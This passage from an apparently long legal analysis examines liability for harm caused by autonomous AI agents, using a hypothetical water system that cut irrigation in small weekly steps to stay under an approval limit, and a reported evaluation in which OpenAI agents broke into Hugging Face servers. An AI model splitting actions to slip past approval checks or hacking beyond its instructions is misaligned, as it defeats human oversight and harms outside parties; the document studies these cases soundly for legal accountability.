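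The farmers' best argument is probably that their loss was not purely economic. In many places irrigators have a legal right to a share of the water, and a cut that infringes that right harms something they own. Dead fruit trees would also count as damaged property, but a field left unplanted would not.

Applied to the three heads of loss, the limits knock out different things.

| Loss | Would it have happened anyway? | Scope of the risk | Other people's choices | Pure economic loss |
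|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm income and land value, 35 million | In part, because of the drought | Within it | No obstacle | Barred, unless farmers had a water right, suffered physical damage or fit an exception |
| Relocation, 10 million | Two chances in three for the average migrant | Probably within it | No obstacle if leaving was reasonable | Barred, with the same exceptions |
| Riot damage, 15 million | Unknown | Probably outside it | Probably fatal | No obstacle, because property was damaged |

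A court can divide a loss of farm income between the drought and the cuts, but it can't divide a relocation, because a family either moves or stays. An expert would estimate what the harvest would have been worth with the water that was cut, then subtract the value of the actual harvest. A farmer who lost 40,000, including 15,000 because of the cuts, can claim the 15,000 without proving that the cuts were the main cause of the loss.

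The claim for riot damage fails for nearly the opposite reason. Broken windows and burnt stock are the kind of harm that negligence law exists to compensate, but the authority is too far removed from the shopkeepers. Unless a water right or one of the exceptions applies, the authority might pay for almost none of the 60 million.

### What logs and reruns could prove

Engineers can test the start of the causal chain, from the system's limits to the cuts, much more directly than anyone can test the rest.

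Good logs would show which data the system received each week, what it forecast, which plans it compared and which commands it sent to the gates. They could rule out a broken sensor or an employee who changed the deliveries by hand. To find out what a different limit would have done, engineers would restore the same version of the system, give it the same data, and check that it reproduces the real ten weeks. Then they would change only the limit and run the system many times, since some AI models give different answers to the same input. They would also need a model of the river, because each week's cut alters the data the system receives the next week.

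The reruns might help the farmers less than their lawyers expect. Suppose the authority had required approval for any change of 5 points or more over a fortnight. The real cuts would have triggered that limit in the second week. But a rerun might show the system slowing to 2.4 points a week, or 4.8 a fortnight, and still cutting 24 points over the ten weeks without needing approval. In that case, the limit would have prevented only 6 of the 30 points. A cap on the total cut since the start of the drought would have stopped the system from avoiding approval this way. Both sides would therefore argue over which limit a careful authority would have chosen, and the reruns would estimate how many points each limit would have prevented.

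The taskforce expects courts to accept experiments of this kind. According to Mandagere, its statement says that expert evidence, "in particular, expert evidence obtained through experimentation", can sometimes fill gaps in the factual record. The taskforce was less confident about causation in general. The Law Gazette reports its warning that "liability gaps" may emerge where autonomous systems make the decisions.

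A rerun cannot show what families would have done with more water. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare the district with similar ones that went through the same drought without the cuts, and ask households when and why they decided to leave. Their estimate would have a margin of error, which could matter more than anything in the logs. If the estimate of 4,000 moves that would have happened anyway could be off by 1,000 in either direction, the cuts caused between 1,000 and 3,000 of the moves, or between 17 and 50 percent. Even at the upper end, the migrants would fall just short of the more than 50 percent they need to win.

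The claimants also have to obtain the records. *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* describes how difficult this is after a crash involving a self-driving vehicle. The law requires the vehicle to record only a narrow set of data, which may not show how the crash happened. Manufacturers hold more data but need not share it, so users may have to go to court for it. In the UK, users also face a legal presumption that computers work reliably.

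If the records never existed, English courts can count their absence against the defendant. In Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company (2010), a shipping company had failed to measure the noise that a worker said had damaged his hearing. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's own breach of duty has made something hard to prove, judges should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would apply this to a company that should have recorded an AI system's inputs but did not. If a vendor overwrote the old version of the water system with an update, the court might then be inclined to believe the farmers' expert about what the old version would have done.

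## Negligence and criminal intent when the system acted on its own

To win a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care to people in the claimant's position, broke it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and caused the loss by doing so. Duty and breach do not depend on what the AI system "intended", because the court is judging the defendant's conduct. For most serious crimes, however, a prosecutor has to prove that some human being meant to do wrong or knew what was going on, and when a system acted on its own there may be no such person.

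### Duty and breach

A developer or vendor cannot escape a negligence claim just because the farmers never bought anything from it. In MacPherson v Buick (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the maker of a car with a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. The House of Lords gave British consumers a similar right in Donoghue v Stevenson (1932), where a woman said she had fallen ill from ginger beer that a friend had bought her and that had a dead snail in the bottle.

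Both cases concerned bodily injury. Suppose the claimant here is a farmer whose fruit trees died, so the limits on claims for pure economic loss do not apply. Suppose also that the court treats the water authority like a private company and does not apply the special rules for public bodies.

The case against the deployer is the easiest to make. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* attributes harm from agents to causes that usually include overbroad authority, weak escalation rules and too little oversight. By not capping the total, the water authority gave the system too much authority and left the escalation rule too weak. The article suggests focusing more on who delegated authority to the system than on whether a human was nominally in the loop. That seems right for negligence, because a person chose to delegate on a particular day, and a court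 can ask whether that choice was reasonable then.

Managers may not know that their organisation is using an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that this does not excuse a company's directors, because they have a duty to keep themselves informed. On this view, directors ought to have known about harm from an agent that staff adopted without permission.

The vendor built the screens without a running total. It could reply that the authority never asked for one, but a court would probably expect a firm that specialises in such systems to offer the feature or at least warn its customers, because it should know more than they do about how limits fail. American courts have begun to let people sue vendors directly. In Mobley v Workday (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to argue that a company selling AI screening software had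 acted as the agent of the employers who used it. The ruling came at an early stage of a discrimination case, so it is only weak evidence of how a court would treat a negligence claim.

The developer is the hardest to sue. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the gaps in liability as especially serious for the companies that build the models, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents on how careful they have to be. A model may have thousands of uses, so nobody could reasonably expect its developer to study irrigation in one district, but it is more reasonable to expect tests for general tendencies. If the developer's tests had shown that the model splits large actions into small ones to stay below a limit, not disclosing this would be a breach. If the developer had never run such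 a test, the farmer would have to persuade the court that a careful developer would have.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour. The man who was supposed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether that was careless, and he put the test as an inequality. If *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, leaving the precaution out is negligent when

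*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk completely. When a precaution only reduces the risk, its cost is compared with how much it lowers the expected loss.

Suppose a yearly review of cumulative cuts would cost the water authority 0.2 million. Without it, each year carries a 2 percent chance of a disaster like the one in the water case, with losses of 60 million. The review would halve that chance rather than remove it, because a ten-week run of cuts can begin and end between two reviews. The expected loss is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 million a year without the review and 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 million with it. The authority could prevent 0.6 million of expected loss for 0.2 million, so leaving out the review is negligent.

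The formula counts losses no matter who suffers them. An authority that considered only its own budget would skip the review, because the farmers and shopkeepers bear the 60 million.

The 2 percent is invented, and a real court would have no better figure, because nobody has run systems like this for long enough to know how often they fail. The 60 million is also open to dispute, because the drought would have caused part of that loss anyway. The cuts accounted for a third of the departures, and if they also accounted for a third of the losses, *L* is only 20 million.

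| Yearly risk without the review | Loss counted | Expected loss prevented by the review | Is it worth 0.2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 million | 0.6 million | Yes |
| 0.5% | 60 million | 0.15 million | No |
| 2% | 20 million | 0.2 million | Exactly even |
| 5% | 20 million | 0.5 million | Yes |

Even with the full 60 million, the review is worth its cost only if the disaster would happen more than about once in 150 years. A judge would have to estimate that frequency for a system that may have been running for two or three years. Hand himself admitted in 1949 that the cost of care is the only one of the three quantities that can ever be measured, and that often even it can't be.

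In practice, judges and juries rarely do the calculation. They look at near misses, warnings the defendant received, and what other organisations do. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried one at the time, but Hand's court still found the owners at fault because a radio was cheap and the danger was obvious. A water authority that doesn't cap its totals would be unwise to argue that other authorities don't either.

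The missing probability also matters less when a precaution is cheap. Suppose an automatic alarm on the running total costs 10,000 a year and halves the risk. Even if the loss is only 20 million, the alarm is worth having if the disaster would otherwise happen more than once in a thousand years. The farmer's lawyer should therefore base the argument on the alarm and leave out the review.

Negligence leaves some of the loss uncovered even when the authority pays for the review. The authority has then taken the care the formula requires, but an expected 0.6 million of loss a year remains, for which nobody is at fault. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises this problem for agents in general, suggesting that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders. That is an argument for liability without fault, but it doesn't help a defendant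 who left out the alarm.

### When nobody predicted what the system would do

The vendor and the authority would probably both lose if they argued that nobody foresaw ten small cuts in a row, even though they would be right that the law does not expect people to guard against the unforeseeable.

A defendant is liable in negligence only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen. In the leading case, a ship called the Wagon Mound leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour in 1951, and about two days later sparks from welding on a wharf set the oil alight. The Privy Council, then Australia's highest court of appeal, ruled in 1961 that the ship's charterers were not liable for the fire. They could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but on the evidence they could not have known that it would burn on water.

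Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963) reached the opposite result. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but anyone could see that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp. The House of Lords held that burns were therefore a foreseeable kind of harm, even though they came about in an unexpected way.

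In the water case, the weekly steps of 3 points are like the explosion in Edinburgh, a surprising way for the harm to happen. But the approval rule was there to prevent the harm itself, a farming district losing so much water that its trees die, so the defence fails for the dead trees. It works much better against the claim for riot damage, because the authority, like the Wagon Mound's charterers, could foresee one kind of damage and a different kind followed.

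Liability depends a good deal on how lawyers describe the harm. In Doughty v Turner Manufacturing (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. Burns from a splash might have been foreseeable, but the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted a minute or two later. The Court of Appeal refused to compensate a man who was burned. If an explosion is not a different kind of harm from a dropped lamp, it is hard to see why an eruption is a different kind from a splash. A water authority's lawyers would cite Doughty and describe the harm as narrowly as the judge allowed.

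Blycha and colleagues extend the argument from Hughes. They argue that because the kind of harm is what counts, an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk, and a deployer cannot use it as a defence. They add that deployers now ought to know about such harm because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions.

This argument is persuasive up to a point. If every harm an agent does counted as foreseeable because agents are unpredictable, foreseeability would no longer limit liability. A sensible approach is to judge foreseeability by what the system has the power to do. A system that controls irrigation gates can foreseeably leave people without water, and an agent with access to a company's files can foreseeably delete or leak them. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so a break-in was a foreseeable kind of harm, even if nobody expected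 hundreds of agents to organise one through a message board.

Even a small risk can be enough for negligence liability. Shipowners whose vessels burned in the same Sydney fire brought a separate case, with different evidence about what the ship's engineer should have known. The Privy Council found that he should have recognised a small risk of fire. Since he could have stopped the leak at no cost, it held the charterers liable.

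### The defence that the AI acted autonomously

So far, it seems that a developer, deployer or user could not escape a civil claim by arguing that the machine acted by itself and so nobody else should answer for it. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) examine this question in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*.

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, and the airline refused to refund the difference. When he complained to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken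 reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. In February 2024 it awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives a wrong answer is much simpler than an agent that spends ten weeks adjusting gates. But the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on how complex the software is. The airline chose to let the chatbot speak to customers, just as the water authority chose to let its system control the gates.

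Google's AI summaries, which a German court ruled on in June 2026, make the argument even harder to defend. Google can say that other people wrote the pages its search engine links to, but its own system writes the summaries, so it has no outside author to blame for a false statement in one.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to everyone in the supply chain, including the developer, vendor and deployer.

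AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that "the AI did it", but they keep their other defences, including that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that someone else was more at fault. A lawyer can still use the evidence that would have supported the barred defence to argue that no reasonable person would have expected what the AI did. The statute prevents a verdict that blames the software and leaves the victim with nobody to sue, but the claimant still has to prove negligence.

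### What the UK and Singapore think existing law covers

Some official bodies think that ordinary law already covers much of the harm AI systems cause when they act on their own. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person in English law. Nobody can sue it, so any claim has to be brought against a person or company. The ordinary rules of negligence apply to those who develop, supply and use the system, including professionals. A doctor or solicitor can be liable for relying on an AI tool carelessly and, as such tools become standard, for carelessly failing to use one.

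Vicarious liability helps victims less. It makes an employer pay for a wrong committed by an employee. Software has no legal duties to breach, so on the orthodox view it commits no wrong for which the employer could be liable. The claimant has to find fault in the organisation's own conduct, such as how it set the system's limits.

Singapore's discussion paper of May 2026 likewise examines how far existing law goes before proposing anything new. The country's courts have already handled a related case, Quoine v B2C2 (2020), in which a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that the seller must have known the prices were a mistake. No human had been involved in the sales, so Singapore's Court of Appeal treated the programmer's knowledge as the relevant knowledge. It found that he had not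 known of any mistake and ruled for the seller.

That solution suits a program that follows fixed rules somebody wrote, and the court made clear that it was dealing with such a program. It would give an odd result in the water case, because nobody wrote an instruction to cut 3 points a week, and a court looking at what the programmers intended would find no intention to harm the district. A civil court can ask about reasonable care instead, but a criminal court often has to find intention before it can convict.

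### Crimes that require intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal hacking law in the United States. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) sets out what a prosecutor would have to prove under each of the Act's relevant provisions.

| Offence | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| Obtaining information from a computer | Intentional access without authorisation |
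| Computer fraud | Intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code | Knowingly sending it, and intending the damage |
| Causing damage through unauthorised access | Intentional access, and recklessness about the damage |

All four fit badly when an agent breaks in by itself. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not learn until days later that their models were inside Hugging Face's servers. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute.

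Cohen and colleagues are more inclined to see a case, based on recklessness. A company might be consciously disregarding a known risk if it switches off safeguards and tells a very capable model with even a limited internet connection to exploit software flaws. That may well describe what happened. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the statute still requires that somebody accessed the computer intentionally.

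Their precedents have the same weakness, because both involve deliberate acts, whereas nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. In United States v. Morris (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across university and military computers and crashed many of them. He had not wanted the damage, but he had released the program to get into other people's machines, and the court found that intention sufficient. In the other case, a car manufacturer's remote update allegedly damaged a customer's vehicle, and the company had meant to send the update.

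Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who also spoke to Johnson, thinks companies can't keep using this excuse. The first company whose agents broke out of a test could say it had no idea they would. After several such incidents, he argues, a company that runs the same sort of test knows what may happen.

The number of agents makes this argument stronger. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in its July evaluation. Suppose each agent had a one in a thousand chance of breaking into an outside system, independently of the others. The chance that none of them would do so is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A company that knew those odds could hardly call a break-in an accident. But real agents copy one another, so their actions are not independent, and nobody knew the odds. Courts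 are also reluctant to treat statistical knowledge as guilty knowledge in criminal cases. A firm that builds enough bridges can be nearly sure that some workers will die, but building another bridge does not make it guilty of murder.

At the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published accounts of the July incident would make them read like an indictment with a confession in it. The substitution works because American law makes a company criminally liable for what its employees do on its behalf. But that liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. When an AI agent takes the employee's place, there is no employee's intent to attribute to the company.

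Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, that AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, "and yet no ...". In his own article, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

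Weil's warning is convincing for crimes that require intent, but less so for civil claims. Ohm told the senators that state negligence and product liability law, and the rules against unfair and deceptive business practices, could already apply. OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring tools in July is the sort of omission that negligence law covers. Ohm still wanted new legislation, partly because the alternative is years of confusing case law. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, one of Ohm's proposals was to let people sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The statute already allows some civil claims, but only for a violation, so a victim faces the same problem of intent as a prosecutor.

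### Objective standards for agents without intentions

If liability depends on intention, and AI systems have none, people could escape liability by using software for jobs they would otherwise give to a person. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose preventing this with objective standards, which judge conduct without regard to actual intent. A court could treat the system as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable results of what it did, or ask whether the conduct met a standard of reasonable care. The people who design, deploy and use the system would be liable, since software has no money and fines cannot deter it.

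The Institute for Law & AI describes a related idea, under which an AI agent violates the law if it does something that would be illegal for a human to do. In the water case, both approaches have much the same result. The authority would have to answer for the system as it would for a manager who had made the same cuts, without any debate about what goes on inside a neural network.

Treating the software's "intent" as the company's seems fair enough for compensation, because the money goes to people who lost something. Punishment is harder to justify. If a court decides that the software "intended" a break-in and then convicts the company of intentional hacking, the conviction rests on a state of mind that nobody had. The court can avoid this problem by considering whether people took reasonable care.

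*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) compares two ways of adapting criminal law. One, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, would treat an AI's conduct as that of the company that controls it and benefits from it, much as if the AI were an employee. Courts would infer the guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove and that this approach ignores how good the company's safeguards were.

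Slabe prefers a new offence modelled on a British one. Since 2025, a large organisation in the UK has been guilty of a crime if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under the AI version, a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above some threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed it. The company, which holds the records, could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions, so the trial would be mainly about its safeguards.

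This looks like the most promising of the proposals for criminal law, because it punishes a failure that people actually committed. Slabe calls it, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. Reversing the burden is a serious step in a criminal trial, though it is easier to accept when the defendant is a company, which cannot go to prison. The draft also leaves a gap, because it applies to a defendant that "developed and deployed" the system. That describes OpenAI in July but nobody in the water case, where the developers and deployers were separate organisations.

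### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The main attempt to fix the hacking statute is a bill from two US senators, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out its three main provisions:

1. **Operators.** Those who run an agent face criminal and civil liability if they know that it will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking.
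2. **Developers.** Those who build an agent face criminal and civil liability if they fail to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking, and they knew or should have known that it was capable of hacking.
3. **Prosecutors.** The US Attorney General and the attorneys general of the states may prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the statute's hacking crimes.

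The clause on operators may change less than its supporters hope. If it requires operators to know what their agent will do, a court would still need proof that they knew, and OpenAI's staff could say in July that they did not know. Hawley has described the rule differently. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the bill would make users liable for "reckless deployment", which only requires that they ignored an obvious risk. A court could find recklessness far more easily than knowledge.

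The developers' clause is the main innovation. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the clause would do for hacking roughly what Ayres and Balkin recommend. It would have applied to OpenAI in July, since the company was testing its models for hacking ability, and the argument would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Hawley's own summary differs here too, and uses the phrase "reckless design". The wording will matter a great deal to executives, because Murphy has said that they could go to prison. Many people who would accept a fine for carelessness would want proof of something worse before jailing anyone.

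Giving powers to the states might prove important in practice. The Justice Department can decide not to pursue AI companies, but it would be unusual for every state attorney general to do the same, and several have already acted against OpenAI.

It is unclear from the coverage whether the bill has been formally introduced. Hawley and Murphy "announced" it on 1 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service (*Senators Hawley, Murphy Announce Bipartisan AI Agent Accountability Act*, 2026). LaCasse describes plans to introduce it, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators had already done so.

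Bailey, the former Justice Department official, objects to changing the law in this way. Hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology, and he doubts that rewriting this one for AI agents would help. His objection has some merit, since a statute that defines "agent" in 2026 may be out of date by 2028. But the present law, though neutral in wording, covers a break-in by a person and probably misses the same break-in by an agent.

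Other objections are political. At the September hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. The Trump administration says it wants AI companies to be liable for the harm they do, but it prefers to rely on existing law. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. If the administration is relying on lawsuits to keep AI safe, it has a reason to want them to be effective.

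"Reasonable safeguards" will be difficult to define. Almost any model that is good at writing software can also find flaws in it, so nearly every developer "should have known", and liability will depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which users can download, run on their own hardware and strip of their safety limits. The developer can't switch off these copies or monitor what they do. If a court decided that reasonable safeguards must include those abilities, the bill would effectively ban capable open-weight models, and Congress should then debate that ban openly.

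Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it, because the record can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. This is good advice, and it might make people more careful about approving such decisions, but it could also lead companies to put more effort into the record than into the safeguards. A record showing that a company identified a danger and did nothing about it would be strong evidence for the prosecution.

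The bill would not help the farmers in the water case, because the system did not break into any computer and had permission to operate every gate it closed.

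## Liability without proof of fault

A victim who sues for negligence loses if everybody took reasonable care. Even if the water authority paid for a yearly review of its system, an expected loss of 0.6 million a year would remain, and the farmers and shopkeepers would bear it. Strict liability would make somebody else pay. The claimant would still have to prove what caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless.

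The law imposes liability without proof of fault in three main ways. Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. A special rule makes anyone who carries on a dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit at work.

### Defective products

William Greenman was injured when a power tool his wife had given him threw out a piece of wood that hit him on the forehead. In Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963), California's Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to prove the manufacturer was negligent. It reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries from defective products because the people injured cannot protect themselves. Most American states adopted similar rules, and the European Community passed a directive on the same principle in 1985.

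The claimant has to prove a defect, some damage, and a causal link between them. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack and injures someone, the bottler has to pay, however careful it was. That rule rarely helps people harmed by software, because every copy of a program is the same, so their complaint is nearly always about its design or its warnings. In many American states, a claimant who attacks a design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, and the court weighs the cost of that alternative against the risk, which is close to the Hand formula for negligence.

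In the water case, farmers suing the vendor would therefore argue about the missing running total again. They could point to a good alternative design, an alarm on the total, which would cost 10,000 a year. They would not need to investigate how the vendor's engineers had worked, because the court would be judging the product.

American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In Garcia v. Character.AI (2025), a mother sued the developer of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court let her product liability claim go ahead because it concerned defects in the app's design, not the ideas the chatbot expressed. This was an early ruling by a trial court, and the parties later settled.

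### The EU's new rules

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's own machine or in the cloud. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product.

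If the vendor sold the water system after that date, it would be liable as the manufacturer. The developer could be liable as the maker of a component if the model itself was defective. The authority is most plainly at fault, but the directive would not make it liable unless it had substantially modified the system, and setting a goal and some limits is ordinary use.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates is also responsible for defects that appear later, including those it could have prevented with a security update.

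The directive's rules on evidence are meant to help people who cannot find out how a complex product works. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements designed to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

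They also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may abolish it. The defence could matter a great deal for AI models that behave in ways their developers did not expect. It would not protect the vendor here, because anyone could have found the problem by adding up the weekly cuts.

A bigger problem for the farmers is that the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and it does not cover financial loss without injury or damage.

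| Loss in the water case | On the list? |
|---|---|
| Farm income and land value, 35 million | No. Most of it is purely financial, and even dead fruit trees are professional property |
| Relocation, 10 million | No. The migrants spent money, but nothing they owned was damaged |
| Riot damage, 15 million | Only for homes, private cars and other property not in exclusively professional use |

A shopkeeper who lived above the shop might qualify for damage to the building, but would still have to link the riot to the defect. A farmer who developed clinical depression after losing the farm would also have suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, although the 60 million includes nothing for illness. The directive does not cover what nearly everyone else lost, so its help with evidence is of no use to them.

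### The directive that the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of these people. It dealt with claims based on fault and could have applied to claims against deployers such as the water authority. National law would still have decided which losses counted. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had proved the defendant's fault, they could also have presumed that the fault caused the system to act as it did.

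In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states. Industry groups had argued that the new Product Liability Directive and the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of it, opposed the decision. The announcement came the same week that US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, and critics suspected that the Commission was giving in to pressure. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October.

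The farmers lost little by not having the presumption. It would have linked the authority's failure to set a cap to the system's cuts, a link that logs and reruns can already establish, but it would not have linked the cuts to any family's departure. The loss is greater for people who cannot explain the system's output, such as a job applicant who suspects that an employer's badly tested screening software rejected her.

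### Dangerous activities

In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through old mine shafts underneath and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. In Rylands v Fletcher (1868), the House of Lords held Rylands liable although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do harm if it escaped.

American courts apply a broader version of strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Anyone who carries on such an activity must pay for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. The victim doesn't need to prove a defect, which is a large advantage over product liability. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, suggests that AI companies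 could face this kind of liability if courts start treating AI like explosives, and that this would shift risk from the public to the companies.

The water authority would win a case under this rule. It held water back rather than letting it escape, as happened in Rylands, and distributing irrigation water is an ordinary activity whose main risks are financial. The rule fits OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 better, because removing safeguards from capable models and telling them to find exploits is unusual and hazardous. But the intruders copied data and credentials, and courts have so far limited the rule to physical harm. Applying it to AI development in general would be harder still, since millions of people use the same models for ordinary tasks such as writing emails.

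### Why a careful operator might have to pay

Steven Shavell published the main economic argument for strict liability in 1980. In negligence cases, courts ask whether people took enough care in what they were doing, but rarely whether they should have been doing it at all, or so much of it. Shavell called how much people do something their level of activity.

Suppose the water system saves the authority 0.6 million a year. The yearly review costs 0.2 million, which leaves a gain of 0.4 million. The review cuts the expected loss to other people from 1.2 million a year to 0.6 million. All the figures in the table are in millions a year.

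| The authority's choice | Its result under negligence | Its result under strict liability | Result for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the system without the review | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Run the system with the review | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Do not run the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Negligence and strict liability both make the review worth paying for. But under negligence, an authority that pays for the review owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it runs the system and gains 0.4 million while other people lose 0.6 million. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the 0.6 million as well, so it does better to switch the system off, which is also better overall.

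In principle, a court could reach the same result under negligence law by ruling that running the system at all was unreasonable. But the judge would then have to estimate the system's total value. Strict liability leaves that estimate to the authority, which has the figures and is much better placed to make it.

The argument depends on victims recovering most of what they lose. With a gain of 0.4 million and a remaining harm of 0.6 million, strict liability leads the authority to switch the system off only if damages cover more than two thirds of the harm. If courts refuse to compensate the riot damage, a quarter of the total, expected damages fall to 0.45 million and the authority still switches the system off. If they also refuse the relocation costs, expected damages fall to 0.35 million and the system is worth running again. Removing the need to prove fault therefore achieves little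 if the limits on causation and economic loss stay as they are.

Strict liability can also stop systems that are worth running. Suppose the water system brought another 0.3 million a year to towns downstream, which pay the authority nothing for it. The total gain would be 0.7 million, more than the harm, but the authority would switch the system off because its own gain is only 0.4 million. Full compensation also gives victims who could easily protect themselves less reason to do so, though this is a minor concern for farmers who cannot get water from anywhere else.

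### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil thinks current law is too lenient on rogue agents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and deploying the most capable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, because serious risks remain even when a developer takes every precaution a court would require. Developers know more about their models than judges or regulators do, so he wants them to have a financial reason to look for precautions that nobody else has thought of.

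Ordinary damages do not work for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has and there may be no working court to sue in afterwards. Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier. When a smaller accident reveals that a company risked a much bigger one, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the bigger risk.

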